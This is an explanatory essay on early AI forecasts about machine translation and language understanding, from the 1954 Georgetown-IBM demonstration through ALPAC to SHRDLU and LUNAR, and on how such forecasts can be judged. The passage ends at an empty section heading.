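# Early AI forecasts about speech and language, and why AI timelines have been wrong

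## What is an AI timeline forecast, and how can one be judged?

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will gain a stated ability. Most current timelines concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly a system that can do most kinds of human work at least as well as people can. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), for example, reports a standing panel's predictions of when AGI will arrive.

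Researchers were predicting when advances in AI would happen long before "timelines" became the usual word for such forecasts. From the 1950s on, they predicted machines that would translate, understand speech and hold a conversation, but most of the predicted dates passed before anyone had built such machines. The old forecasts are useful because we can already check them, unlike a forecast about 2040.

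Checking a forecast takes some care, because much depends on how the forecaster words the ability. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, describes a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. The median date for the full automation of labour was 2116, 69 years later, though the two may sound like nearly the same event to an outsider.

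### The parts of a forecast

Take an invented case. In 1970 someone predicts that by 1980 a machine will answer telephone enquiries about trains. Written out in full, the prediction has five parts:

- An ability: the machine takes a caller's spoken question about departures and gives the right answer, with no clerk on the line.
- A date: 31 December 1980.
- A probability: 70 per cent.
- Conditions: the railway pays ten researchers for the whole period.
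- A resolution criterion, which is the test, fixed in advance, that decides whether the forecast came true: 100 passengers ring up in the last week of 1980, and at least 90 get the right departure time.

The ability usually takes the most work to define. A forecast should specify whether the machine only has to exist in a laboratory or has to serve real stations. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between a capability's first appearance, its wide use, and its measurable effects on society. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right. In American manufacturing, productivity gains came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity, although software can spread much faster.

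A forecaster who writes "as well as a human" must also decide which human. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which sets out a way of grading definitions of AGI, includes among its criteria how precisely a definition specifies the people the machine is compared with. The railway's machine would have to perform much better to match a clerk with twenty years at the enquiry desk than to match one in their first week. The standard can also be absolute, such as 90 right answers in 100.

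Old forecasts often lack a probability. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for the track record of forecasts made at least ten years ahead. He found that forecasters mostly gave no degree of confidence, or used words like "possibly" and "likely", which different people interpret very differently. Without a number, even a complete list of hits and misses is hard to interpret. A forecaster who is right half the time has done well if each forecast had a stated probability of 50 per cent, but badly if each had 90 per cent. A single miss also proves little against the railway forecaster, whose 70 per cent predictions should fail three times in ten.

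Somebody has to be able to apply the resolution criterion when the forecast comes due. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) includes instructions for AI agents that write forecasting questions. The agents must define every relevant term and make sure that some source will settle the answer on the closing date. A question about world investment in AI "according to a report published by Gartner, McKinsey, or similar" fails, partly because nobody knows whether such a report will exist. Muehlhauser gives an older example, a 1967 forecast that the United States would have about 232 million people aged 14 and over by 2000. The forecast was precise, but the two sources that a later study found for checking it disagreed, and one of them counted people from the age of 15.

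The test also has to stay the same, or someone has to work out how the new version relates to the old. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) looks at what happened when METR, an organisation that measures the length of the tasks AI systems can complete, revised its measure. Among the seven systems with scores on both versions, each doubling on the old version corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one. Anyone who drew a trend line through the old scores and continued it with the new ones, without converting them, would have read off the wrong date.

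### Missed, met too narrowly, or impossible to judge

Suppose that on the last day of 1980 the best railway machine gives 60 correct answers out of 100. The forecast has missed its date. If a machine reaches 90 in 1983, the forecast was off by three years. People could reasonably call that a small error or a large one, but they would agree on what happened.

The forecaster could instead have specified in 1970 that ten practised callers would speak from a quiet room and choose their questions from a list of 500 sentence patterns. If the machine then gets 93 out of 100 in 1980, the forecast has come true. A newspaper reader who had pictured any passenger, on any telephone, asking in any words, will still feel let down and may remember the forecast as a broken promise. The reader and the forecaster disagree about what the goal was, even though they agree about what the machine can do.

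Forecasting websites such as Metaculus have to set concrete criteria before anyone can enter a prediction. Sarma and colleagues argue that this makes the target narrower than most people's idea of AGI, so it is easier to reach and will probably be reached sooner. In early 2026, the Metaculus median for AGI was about 2033, compared with 2047 in the survey of researchers.

In a third version, the forecaster wrote only that "by 1980 machines will be handling telephone enquiries". At the end of 1980, one station has a machine that deals with simple calls and passes the rest to a clerk. An admirer counts this as a success and a critic does not, and no further evidence about the machine will settle the disagreement, because the forecaster never specified what counts as handling enquiries. Muehlhauser found real forecasts with the same problem. A 1964 forecast of "sophisticated, high-IQ machines"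 by 2000 leaves unclear whether a machine would count if it did well on IQ tests but could do nothing else. Another forecast from that year was for a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991. It came true in different decades depending on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of people.

A vague forecast can still be proved wrong. If no machine anywhere had answered a single call by 1980, the railway prediction would be false on every reasonable reading. A careful reader can also sometimes recover a checkable claim from a loose one. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, recommend looking for the most reasonable version that evidence could prove wrong, and they warn against exaggerating the claims of people one disagrees with and toning down those of one's friends. They also want the judge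 to work from the forecaster's original words. Later explanations are poor evidence, because people misremember themselves as having been right. Hindsight distorts the judge's view as well, because once a problem has turned out to be hard, it seems that everybody should have seen it coming.

### Project estimates and open-ended forecasts

The railway prediction could be either a project estimate or an open-ended forecast. In a project estimate, the people who will do the work forecast what they will deliver, by when and with what resources. The ten researchers would be making one if they offered to deliver the machine to the railway by 1980 in return for ten years' pay. An open-ended forecast is a dated prediction about the field as a whole, with no plan or budget behind it. A professor with no part in the work would be making one if he wrote in a magazine that machines will be answering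 the telephones by 1980.

Armstrong and colleagues make much the same distinction, between "timelines" and "plans". Their timelines include the prediction, which they trace to the mathematician Alan Turing in 1950, that a machine would pass a test of human-like conversation by 2000. A plan, in their sense, is a conditional prediction that something will succeed if someone carries it out. They count as a plan the 1955 proposal for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College, where ten people were to spend two months on artificial intelligence.

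If the railway stops paying after two years, the condition on the researchers' estimate is no longer met, so it would be unfair to mark the estimate wrong. The professor's forecast has no such condition and could still be marked wrong, though an open-ended forecast usually rests on assumptions about money too, whether or not its author states them.

Another difference is that the researchers can affect the result. They can work harder as the date approaches, or look for the easiest way to pass the test, which may not produce the machine the railway wanted. They probably helped write the test. Their estimate was also a request for money, so they had one reason to promise something impressive and another to promise something they could achieve. A project estimate that comes true is therefore good evidence about the project but weaker evidence about the field.

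Both sorts of forecaster can suffer from optimism bias, a tendency to expect good outcomes sooner or more often than they occur. The planning fallacy applies to project estimates, where people underestimate how long their own project will take even when they know that similar projects have run late. Armstrong and colleagues, citing psychological research, note that project managers are often quite good at estimating the length of projects they are not directly involved in. Forecasts miss for many reasons, so it takes a run of misses in the same direction, rather than one late machine, to suggest either error.

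### Four language tasks and one sentence

Early forecasts about language concerned several different abilities that are easily confused. An example from the philosopher and translation researcher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel helps distinguish them. In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (Bar-Hillel, 1960), a small boy called John looks for his toy box and finds it: "The box was in the pen." A pen can be a writing tool or an enclosure where small children play. Any reader of English understands "pen" as a playpen here without noticing the ambiguity.

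Speech recognition means turning spoken sound into the words the speaker said. To transcribe John's sentence, a program needs some knowledge of how English sounds, which words exist and which words tend to follow one another. In much of the American South "pen" and "pin" sound alike, so the program may have to use the neighbouring words to choose between them. But it doesn't need to work out which sort of pen it was, because the transcript is the same either way.

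A machine translation program cannot stay neutral like that. In French the writing tool is a *stylo* or a *plume* and the playpen is a *parc*, so the program has to choose. Bar-Hillel argued that people choose correctly because they know the relative sizes of toy boxes, writing pens and playpens, which no dictionary recorded. Reading more of the surrounding text would not help, since writers rarely mention that toy boxes are bigger than fountain pens. He concluded that no existing "or imaginable" program could get the sentence right. Programs now do, so he was wrong about imaginable programs, but he had identified a real obstacle, since the text alone did not supply the knowledge needed to translate it.

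Bar-Hillel also noticed that the difficulty arises before translation itself, in settling what the English means. Working out the meaning of ordinary human language, typed or spoken, is called natural-language understanding. If someone types in the story and asks whether John could have put the box in his pocket along with the pen, the program needs the right sense of "pen" and must also draw conclusions that aren't in the text. People do this constantly. In another of Bar-Hillel's examples, anyone who knows that a room contains exactly eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten and so on indefinitely, without storing each of those facts separately.

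Speech understanding means responding correctly to what a speaker meant, even if the program gets some of the words wrong. If it takes down John's sentence as "A box was in the pen", it has made a recognition error, but it can still answer correctly when asked where the box was. Reddy's *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding* reports that in one set of tests Hearsay-II, a Carnegie-Mellon University program from the 1970s, got about 42 per cent of sentences wrong, but the meaning wrong in only 26 per cent.

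Knowledge of meaning can also help a program identify sounds. In a conversation about nurseries, an unclear syllable is more likely to be "pen" than "pan". *A Framework For Speech Understanding* (Paxton, 1977) used the term "speech-understanding system" for programs that rely heavily on grammar, meaning and context in this way, within a well-specified task.

The last condition made the work much easier. In a program that deals only with nursery furniture, "pen" can only mean a playpen, so the program never has to resolve the ambiguity. Such a small subject area is usually called a restricted domain. A program may do very well inside one and be unable to handle a letter about stationery, so a speech program can pass a demanding test and still fall far short of what its audience expected.

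### The speech plan of 1971

The 1970s language forecast best suited to close study is a five-year plan for speech understanding, because both its targets and its results are on record. A study group under Allen Newell, a pioneer of AI at Carnegie-Mellon, drew up the plan in May 1971 for ARPA, the US defence department's research agency. It was a project estimate with numerical targets, including a vocabulary of 1,000 words and fewer than 10 per cent errors of meaning. Carnegie-Mellon's computer science department published the group's final report in 1971, and a commercial edition, Newell, Barnett and Forgie's *Speech understanding systems*, followed in 1973. Stanford Research Institute, a contractor in the research programme that ARPA went on to fund, cited the 1971 report in its own account of the work.

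Reddy compares the 1971 goals with the performance of the best program in 1976, and calls the plan one of the few five-year predictions in AI research to have come true "on time and within budget". He had a stake in this judgment, since the program came from his own university. Many people nevertheless remember the research programme as a failure.

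## Why did machine translation look three to five years away in 1954?

On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an operator who knew no Russian punched Russian sentences onto cards, and a computer printed them in English a few seconds later. Léon Dostert, a language scholar at Georgetown University, and Cuthbert Hurd, IBM's director of applied science, had led the project. Newspapers across the United States reported the demonstration, many on their front pages, and most of their readers had never heard of a computer translating.

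*The first public demonstration of machine translation* (Hutchins, 2006) describes how the project began. Dostert, who had set up the simultaneous interpreting at the Nuremberg trials, went to the first conference on machine translation in 1952 as a sceptic and left wanting to try a small experiment instead of theorising about the whole problem. His colleague Paul Garvin wrote the linguistic rules, and Peter Sheridan of IBM programmed them. The system had six rules and a dictionary of about 250 entries, and the team chose the sixty or so sentences in advance. Most were about chemistry, such as "They prepare TNT," but the journalists preferred the others, such as "We transmit thoughts by means of speech."

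### One sentence through the machine

One of the reporters' favourite sentences was *vyelyichyina ugla opryedyelyayetsya otnoshyenyiyem dlyini dugi k radyiusu*. In English it read "Magnitude of angle is determined by the relation of length of arc to radius."

The program first looked up each word in the dictionary. If it could not find the whole word, it looked for a stem and an ending. Each entry had one or two English equivalents and up to three numerical codes. The first code selected one of the six rules. The other two were labels that the program could check when it applied the rules for neighbouring words.

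For example, the program split the second word, *ugla*, into the stem *ugl-*, which could mean "coal" or "angle", and the ending *-a*, which could mean "of" or nothing. The stem's first code was 121, an instruction to check the second code of the next entry and take the stem's first English equivalent if that code was 221, or the second if it was 222. The second code of *-a* was 222, so the program chose "angle".

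The ending had its own rule, under code 131. The program checked the third codes of the preceding word for a 23. There was none, so it chose "of" and reversed the order, which turned "angle of" into "of angle". Russian often uses an ending where English uses a preposition, so the program needed this step repeatedly.

At the end of the sentence, the same rule gave a different result. The program had already translated *k* as "to" because the stem *radyius-* had the code 221. The ending *-u* could also mean "to", but the program looked back and found the code 23 on *k*, so it chose the blank equivalent for *-u* and kept the word order. This prevented the sentence from ending with "to to radius".

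| Russian word | Choices in the dictionary | Output |
|---|---|---|
| vyelyichyina | magnitude | magnitude |
| ugla | coal / angle; of / nothing | of angle |
| opryedyelyayetsya | is determined | is determined |
| otnoshyenyiyem | relation / the relation; by / nothing | by the relation |
| dlyini | length; of / nothing | of length |
| dugi | arc; of / nothing | of arc |
| k | to / for | to |
| radyiusu | radius; to / nothing | radius |

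Newspapers cited the machine's choice between "coal" and "angle" as a sign that it could handle ambiguity. Hutchins points out, however, that these are separate words in Russian, *uglya* ("of coal") and *ugla* ("of angle"), which a Russian reader would not confuse. The ambiguity appeared only when Garvin cut off the endings.

### What Dostert and Hurd forecast

Dostert's best-known forecast is in IBM's *701 Translator* (1954), the press release for the event. He said nobody could yet put a Russian book in at one end and take an English book out at the other. But he predicted that "five, perhaps three years hence", the electronic conversion of meaning "in important functional areas of several languages may well be an accomplished fact".

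*Russian is turned into English by a fast electronic translator* (Plumb, 1954) reported Hurd's forecast that IBM would now design a computer specially for translation, which should be ready in three to five years. The Georgetown scholars believed they could finish the "literary" end of the system by then. *It's all done by machine* (Ubell, 1954) reported that Dostert also gave three to five years for machines that could read printed text, so that nobody would have to punch it onto cards.

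Ubell also reported Dostert's estimate that 100 rules would govern 20,000 words "for free translation". Dostert was more cautious in the press release, where he thought that scientific and technical literature might need as many as 100 rules, with the original six remaining basic. The demonstration used six rules for 250 words, or about 42 words per rule. The estimate Ubell reported works out to 200 words per rule, so Dostert expected each rule to cover nearly five times as many words.

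He had some grounds for this. Technical words usually have one specialised meaning within their subject, so he planned to start with a separate dictionary for each technical field and move on to everyday language later. The team had also produced good English on subjects from chemistry to military law, apparently with very few rules. But few reporters repeated the press release's statement that even this small piece of two languages had taken two and a half times as many computer instructions as simulating the flight of a guided missile.

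Hurd's forecast was a project estimate, since IBM was going to build the machine. Dostert's was closer to an open-ended forecast, and it was too vague to score cleanly. He did not specify which "functional areas" were important or how good the translations had to be, and he gave no probability beyond "may well". Even so, it is hard to find a reading on which he was right. Kay (1973), in *Automatic Translation of Natural Languages*, dates the first system in full-scale operation to 1964, at a division of the US Air Force, and people had to edit its output. Dostert could have blamed a late start, because Georgetown received no official support for further research until June 1956, according to Hutchins (2004), in *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954*. But five years from then was 1961, still three years before the Air Force system.

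Later accounts often make the forecast bolder. According to the reference website History of Information, for instance, some of the participants claimed that machine translation would be "a solved problem" within three to five years. This version leaves out "may well", "important functional areas" and Dostert's remark about books. Dostert had also called the demonstration a "Kitty Hawk", after the site of the Wright brothers' first short flights.

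However, the exaggeration started early, and the participants contributed to it. Ubell wrote the next day that scientists from IBM and Georgetown hoped to see such machines "freely translating all languages" within a few years. *Robot translates nimbly* (Kenny, 1954) reported that the two institutions expected much the same. In 1955 Dostert wrote that the experiment had produced "authentic, and clear translation" and had shown that people did not need to edit the text before or after. He also wanted money for more research. The Central Intelligence Agency provided it through the National Science Foundation, about $400,000 at first and nearly $1.5 million later.

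### Why six rules did not become a hundred

Garvin acknowledged in 1967 that the program could look only at adjacent items, choose between at most two English equivalents, and swap only two neighbouring items.

Words with several senses were the most obvious difficulty. The verb *yavlyayetsya* can mean "appears", "constitutes" or "is", among other things. Garvin allowed only the first two, and the program chose between them based on the preceding word. "Vladimir" had a code that selected "appears", as in "Vladimir appears for work late in the morning", while "law" had a code that selected "constitutes". The program translated both sentences well. But given the Russian for "Vladimir is the director", which uses the same verb, it would have chosen "appears" again, because the code for "Vladimir" reflected the verb's meaning in only one sentence.

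The rules also shared codes, so a change in one place could cause an error in another. In the sentence about angles, a 25 on the following word made the program write "the relation" instead of "relation". In a different sentence, a 25 made it write "site" instead of "place". A linguist who removed a 25 from an ending to correct a misplaced "the" might have turned an "angle of site" into an "angle of place". With 250 entries there are 62,500 pairs of neighbours, and with 20,000 there are 400 million. Most of those pairs would never occur, but somebody would have to find the ones that caused errors.

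The sentences that the team chose for the demonstration included no negatives or questions. Each had only one clause, and nearly all the verbs were in the third person. Garvin argued that the program could translate any sentence within its narrow limits once the words were in the dictionary. Hutchins accepts this for chemistry sentences that followed the same patterns, such as "Starch is produced out of potatoes", but not for the general sentences, which depended on codes made to fit them.

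Swapping neighbouring words is not enough to translate longer sentences. Kay gives the example "Claims that John had passed the examination surprised the professor." In Japanese the main verb comes last, so "surprised" has to move past "the professor", and "claims" has to move behind the whole clause about John. A program can do this only if it can identify the subject, the object and which clause sits inside another. Garvin's program did not even distinguish nouns from verbs.

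The Georgetown researchers reached a similar conclusion after studying the 1954 codes for a few months, so they abandoned the method and tried four others. The program they eventually delivered was far larger, but Kay judged that it too had no proper grammar. Its designers had scattered their knowledge of Russian and English throughout the instructions, so each improvement was harder and riskier than the last, until further development became almost impossible.

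### The argument from the box in the pen

In 1951, Yehoshua Bar-Hillel became the first person appointed to work on machine translation, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In 1960, he argued that better rules would not be enough. His example was the sentence "The box was in the pen", where the box is a child's toy box. People understand that "pen" means a playpen because they know a toy box is too big to fit inside a writing pen.

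Grammar doesn't help, because both senses of "pen" are nouns and fit the sentence equally well. A code on "box" that selected "playpen" would get this sentence right, but it would also wrongly select "playpen" in "He left the box and the pen on his desk." To choose correctly every time, a translating machine would need an encyclopedia as well as a dictionary. Bar-Hillel thought giving it one was hopeless, because people know indefinitely many facts. He concluded that fully automatic, high-quality translation was impossible for texts in general, and that researchers should give up either full automation or high quality. He preferred to have a person and a machine share the work.

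The argument is strong against the methods of 1954. If the choice depends on the sizes of objects, no list of neighbouring words will settle it in every case. The argument is weaker as a claim about every possible program, because a machine doesn't have to store each fact separately. It can work out that a room with eight chairs has fewer than ten, as people do.

Victor Yngve, who led the translation project at MIT, accepted the difficulty but not Bar-Hillel's conclusion. He wrote in 1964 that the work had reached a "semantic barrier", and that machines would translate adequately only when they could "understand" the text. He was convinced that fully automatic translation would come one day. But when a government committee asked for his views, he replied that the necessary knowledge was missing and that it was "anybody's guess" how soon anyone would obtain it.

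### The committee's verdict in 1966

The committee was the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), which the National Academy of Sciences set up in April 1964 under John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. It advised the three agencies that had paid for most of the American research: the Department of Defense, the Central Intelligence Agency and the National Science Foundation. Its report, *Language and Machines* (1966), judged the work mainly by its practical value, because that was why the agencies had paid for it.

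The committee found little to support by that standard. It defined machine translation as producing useful text without any human translation or editing, and concluded that nobody had done this for general scientific writing. When the Georgetown project tried to produce useful translations in 1962, after eight years of work, it needed human editors, and the edited versions took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary human translations. There was also no shortage of translators, as one government service had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 in an average month.

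The committee called the early results on simple or selected text "deceptively encouraging". It printed recent translations of a Russian article on space biology by four programs. The article listed guinea pigs among the animals that had flown in space, which the program based on Georgetown's work translated as "the maritime piglets". The Air Force's program translated the phrase for cells of different tissues as "cages of different fabrics". A third program often gave several options for a word, as in "radiation belts/regions/flanges of earth/land/soil". The committee also printed eleven sentences from the 1954 system, including "TNT is produced from coal", and remarked that this earlier output was more readable.

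ALPAC also had evidence from readers. In a 1965 study, D. B. Orr and V. H. Small of the American Institutes for Research gave people Russian documents in three forms: a human translation, the Air Force program's raw output, and the same output after a person had edited it. Compared with people who had the human translation, the others did worse on every measure:

| Subject and version | Less accurate by | Slower by | Comprehension lower by |
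|---|---|---|---|
| Physics, raw output | 10% | 21% | 29% |
| Physics, edited output | 3% | 11% | 13% |
| Earth sciences, raw output | 16% | 21% | 25% |
| Earth sciences, edited output | 5% | 11% | 23% |

A separate experiment by John Carroll, a committee member, gave a much worse figure for speed. His average reader took twice as long over raw machine output as over a human translation. The committee used this result to compare costs. Raw output cost $7.63 per 1,000 Russian words, against $21.60 for a cheap human translation, but it wasted about 80 cents' worth of each reader's time. Human translation was therefore cheaper for any document with at least 18 readers. With Orr and Small's 21 per cent, the break-even point would be somewhere between 65 and 85 readers. Human translation would still be cheaper for widely read documents, and one agency routinely made 175 copies.

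The committee saw "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". It recommended instead funding the study of language with computers, as a science and without any promise of practical translations. It also recommended funding work to improve human translation, including ways to measure quality, reduce delays and give translators computer-made glossaries. In a separate statement, Pierce suggested $2.5 million to $3 million a year for the scientific work.

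### Critics, funding and broken promises

In *ALPAC* (1996), the historian John Hutchins argues that the report's committee should not have compared general-purpose programs, two of them still experimental, with a system built to handle a few prepared sentences. He thinks the committee focused too narrowly on the American government's need for Russian documents and ignored other languages and the needs of business. He also disputes its estimate that the government spent about $20 million over ten years, which included conferences, loosely related linguistics and probably a good deal of computer equipment. He estimates that American research on machine translation cost $12 million to $13 million.

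The first objection is only partly fair. Comparing the two sets of translations cannot show that programs had got worse since 1954, because the 1954 program had a far easier task. But the committee did label the 1954 sentences "simple, or selected, text", and its main point was that success on such text had misled people about other text. Hutchins himself agrees that the translations of the 1960s were poor and that the committee was right to be sceptical.

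In his account, the report ended substantial American funding for about twenty years and convinced the public that machine translation had failed, long before usable systems became common. But the decline had begun before the report. Projects at the universities of Washington and Michigan ended in 1962, and Georgetown received no funding after 1963. A few others continued after the report, including one at the University of Texas that ran until 1975. Nelson (1967) reported in *Science* that only a few American institutions were still working on machine translation.

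The positive recommendations came to nothing because of the bad publicity. Kay, who had worked on translation programs at the RAND Corporation, wrote in 1973 that nobody had acted on any of them, and that even modest proposals involving language and computers were likely to be refused quickly. He put much of the blame on researchers in the late 1950s and early 1960s, when numerous people had obtained government money by promising to deliver high-quality automatic translation "in a very few years". He doubted that any other scientific enterprise had spent so much on "so many projects that promised so little", meaning that their prospects had been poor from the start.

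Kay names no particular contract, so his verdict is an insider's testimony, not a count of missed deadlines. If he was right, these were project estimates from people who needed the money, and they were much firmer than Dostert's "may well".

Kay made no such promise. He described an informal test in which Wallace Sinaiko had the Air Force's system translate a paper in 1964 and its replacement translate the same paper in 1971. The old system left 1.2 per cent of the words untranslated and the new one 2.3 per cent. Editors corrected the new system's output at about 400 words an hour, while translators working from scratch produced about 450. Kay thought researchers could build a translation program far more cheaply and easily than ten years before, but he saw little evidence that it would translate much better.

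## Why did language programs of around 1970 seem to promise so much?

The translation programs that ALPAC reviewed in 1966 had dictionaries and some grammar, but no knowledge of boxes, pens or anything else in the world. Terry Winograd, a doctoral student at MIT, thought this was why they had failed. In *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program for Understanding* (1971), he wrote that every project had stalled because "the computer didn't know what it was talking about".

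He therefore limited his own program, SHRDLU, to a subject so small that it could have nearly all the relevant facts. The subject was a table with a box and some coloured blocks and pyramids, which a simulated robot arm moved around on a screen. People typed ordinary English sentences with a vocabulary of about 200 words, and the program responded to each in 5 to 20 seconds.

In Terry Winograd's sample conversation with his program SHRDLU, a person asks when the program's arm picked up a green pyramid, and then keeps asking why. The program first answers "to get rid of it". It then explains that it was clearing a red cube, so that it could move the cube and build a stack, and finally says it did so "because you asked me to". Earlier programs could not do anything like this.

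### One command about a pyramid

The command "Put the blue pyramid on the block in the box" has two readings. Either the pyramid is already on a block and should go in the box, or the block is in the box and the pyramid should go on top of it. *A Procedural Model of Language Understanding* (Winograd, 1973) explains how the program SHRDLU chose between them.

The sentence starts with a verb, so SHRDLU treated it as a command and looked for a phrase that named the thing to move. The first candidate was "the blue pyramid on the block". SHRDLU checked the meaning of each phrase as soon as it had parsed it, while many programs would have parsed the whole sentence first.

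To check a phrase, the program turned it into a short procedure for finding the object. Winograd gives an example for "a red cube which supports a pyramid", in a programming language called PLANNER:

| Step in the procedure | What the computer looks for |
|---|---|
| (IS ?X1 BLOCK) | a block, which it calls X1 |
| (COLOR-OF ?X1 RED) | X1 is red |
| (EQUIDIMENSIONAL ?X1) | X1 is the same size in every direction, so it is a cube |
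| (IS ?X2 PYRAMID) | a pyramid, which it calls X2 |
| (SUPPORT ?X1 ?X2) | X1 supports X2 |

The computer worked down the steps, checking each one against a list of facts about the scene. If a step failed, the computer went back to its last choice and tried another object. For example, if the first red cube had nothing on top, the last step would fail for every pyramid, and the computer would move on to the next block.

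The program searched for "the blue pyramid on the block" and found nothing, because the blue pyramid was on the bottom of the box. The word "the" implies that a particular object exists, so the program rejected that phrase and tried "the blue pyramid", which matched. It could then interpret "on the block in the box" as a place, since there was a block in the box.

The program turned the command into a goal, and each goal could set up smaller ones. For instance, the arm's hand had to be empty before it could grasp the pyramid. If the hand was holding something, another procedure found a clear space on the table and put the object there. Once the pyramid was on the block, the program printed "OK". It also recorded which goal had led to which, so it could answer "why?" by giving the goal one level up and "how?" by listing the steps below.

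The choice of reading depended on the scene. If another blue pyramid had been on a block, the first phrase would have matched it, and the arm would probably have put that pyramid in the box. With so few objects, usually only one reading fitted.

The program also used some simple assumptions about people. One was that they don't ask the colour of something they have just heard called green. When a person asked "what color is it?" just after the program had mentioned "the green pyramid", the program looked further back for another object and answered "red".

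### Questions about moon rocks

William Woods and his colleagues at the research company Bolt Beranek and Newman built LUNAR for a more practical purpose. It answered geologists' questions about the chemical composition of the rocks Apollo astronauts had brought back. Woods described it as a research prototype that would adapt the machine to ordinary English, so that scientists would not have to learn a different computer language for each data set.

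A geologist could ask LUNAR, for example, for the average concentration of aluminium in rocks rich in alkalis. LUNAR worked out the grammar of the question, then converted the question into a procedure that selected the right rocks, looked up the aluminium figure for each and calculated the average. In this domain "concentration" always meant a chemical measurement, so the program never had to consider whether it meant mental focus.

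Woods's team tested the program at a lunar science conference in Houston in January 1971, where geologists asked it 111 questions. It answered 78 per cent correctly. Another 12 per cent failed because of clerical mistakes, such as errors in dictionary entries, and the remaining 10 per cent because of more serious problems with grammar or meaning. Later accounts often give the success rate as 90 per cent, which is what it would have been without the clerical mistakes.

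The geologists' use of LUNAR was better evidence than the Georgetown demonstration of 1954, because the geologists asking the questions had not built the program. In *Natural Language Understanding Systems Within the AI Paradigm*, Wilks (1974) judged LUNAR to be one of the most robust systems in actual use, since its success depended less on the exact question than its rivals' success did. But the geologists knew what the data covered and had little reason to ask about anything else.

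### What researchers expected, and by when

In December 1970, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, who ran the AI laboratory at MIT, used SHRDLU in a funding proposal, *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971*. They included a long conversation with the program. Before it, they warned that the conversation used most of the program's vocabulary and that the program would do less well if the person decided to "change the subject". After it, they added that SHRDLU could not even discuss how the faces and edges of its blocks were related.

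Minsky and Papert were more hopeful about the long run. They were convinced that a powerful intelligence could cope with the real world using "the equivalent of less than a million statements". Someone who wrote one statement a minute during working hours would finish a million in a little over eight years, so the task sounds large but possible. They expected it to take many years of labour, and thought nobody should start until researchers had convincing prototypes. They did not say when researchers would have those prototypes, or when a machine would understand ordinary language.

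Winograd did not give a date either. He wrote that "some day" computers would understand what people told them and do what people wanted.

The clearest dated forecast came two proposals later, in the laboratory's *Proposal to ARPA for Continued Research on A.I. for 1973*. Minsky and Papert (1973) listed a series of milestones and wrote that they would be "surprised if any of them took as much as three years". In the main one, a technician would tell a machine in ordinary English that the third diode in the row on the left of a circuit board was probably faulty. The machine would have to find the diode with its camera, test it and replace it if necessary. In another, people would extend SHRDLU's abilities by describing the extensions to it in English.

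This project estimate had an unusually clear test of success. The machine could not have a diagram of the board beforehand, the board could not have special markings, and the English had to be whatever a real technician would accept as a clear instruction. Minsky and Papert wrote that they were "firmly committed" to this milestone because they were sure it was within the state of the art. The proposal is dated June 1973, so they expected success by mid-1976 at the latest. No machine could do the job by then. According to Wilks, Winograd had stopped working on SHRDLU by the end of 1974 and had started a new system on entirely different principles.

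Researchers who were reviewing the field, rather than seeking money for a particular laboratory, were more cautious. In *Automated Language Processing*, a review of work from 1971 and 1972, Donald Walker of Stanford Research Institute described a "remarkable amount of activity" (Walker, 1973). But he thought the new programs had become so complex that there were serious questions about whether anyone could apply them soon, and he did not offer a date of his own.

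In his survey of December 1974, Wilks discussed what the programs could do and which theories were right, but did not forecast when the problem would be solved. He called AI "pre-scientific" and wrote that almost none of its achievements were beyond question. He noted that Sir James Lighthill, whose report to a British research council was gloomy about most of AI, had picked out SHRDLU as one of the few hopeful signs. By then, Winograd himself placed SHRDLU in only the "first generation" of language programs.

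Of these documents, only the 1973 proposal set a date. The idea that researchers generally thought they had nearly solved language comes largely from later accounts. One is a forum post, *SHRDLU, understanding, anthropomorphisation and hindsight bias*, which describes great optimism after SHRDLU and a feeling that the solution was "just around the corner". The post doesn't quote anyone from the time, but it suggests a plausible reason for this feeling. Researchers knew that SHRDLU was a fairly simple program, so when it performed well, they could conclude that understanding was simpler than they had thought. Some of this confidence carried over to speech, where ARPA's study group was drawing up its five-year plan in 1971.

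### Jack's birthday present

Minsky and Papert had already seen how much was missing when they turned from blocks to children's stories. In one fable, a fox praises a crow's voice and asks it to sing so that it will drop its meat. A child can say whether the fox really liked the crow's voice. The story's grammar is already easy, and simplifying the English further would not help a program answer that question. The program would need to know about flattery, including that people sometimes speak for reasons other than to tell the truth.

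Eugene Charniak, a graduate student in the laboratory, studied such stories for his 1972 thesis. In one, Penny and Janet go to the shop to buy presents for Jack's birthday, and Janet decides on a top. Penny tells her not to, because Jack already has one. "He will make you take it back," she says.

Readers know at once that "it" is the new top, even though Penny has just mentioned the old one. They know, without being told in the story, that shops take back what they have sold, that people return presents they don't want, and that a boy with one top may not want another.

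Charniak suggested a rule that would give a program some of this knowledge. If a person might not like a present, the program should watch for someone returning it to the shop or suggesting that it be returned. If either happened, the program should conclude that the person did not like the present.

But Charniak then changed the story so that Penny says only that Jack will make Janet take the top back. Nothing earlier suggests that Jack might not like the top, so the program would not be checking for a return. A reader still understands that Jack doesn't want a top. Charniak therefore changed the rule to apply whenever a person might get a present, even without any sign that they would dislike it. He found he could keep inventing variations in which the original rule should have helped but, as worded, did not apply.

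The estimate of a million statements gives little idea of the work involved if a researcher has to test each statement against many stories before it is right. Minsky and Papert acknowledged in 1970 that identifying the necessary knowledge was probably the harder part.

### Why the blocks did not lead to the rest of English

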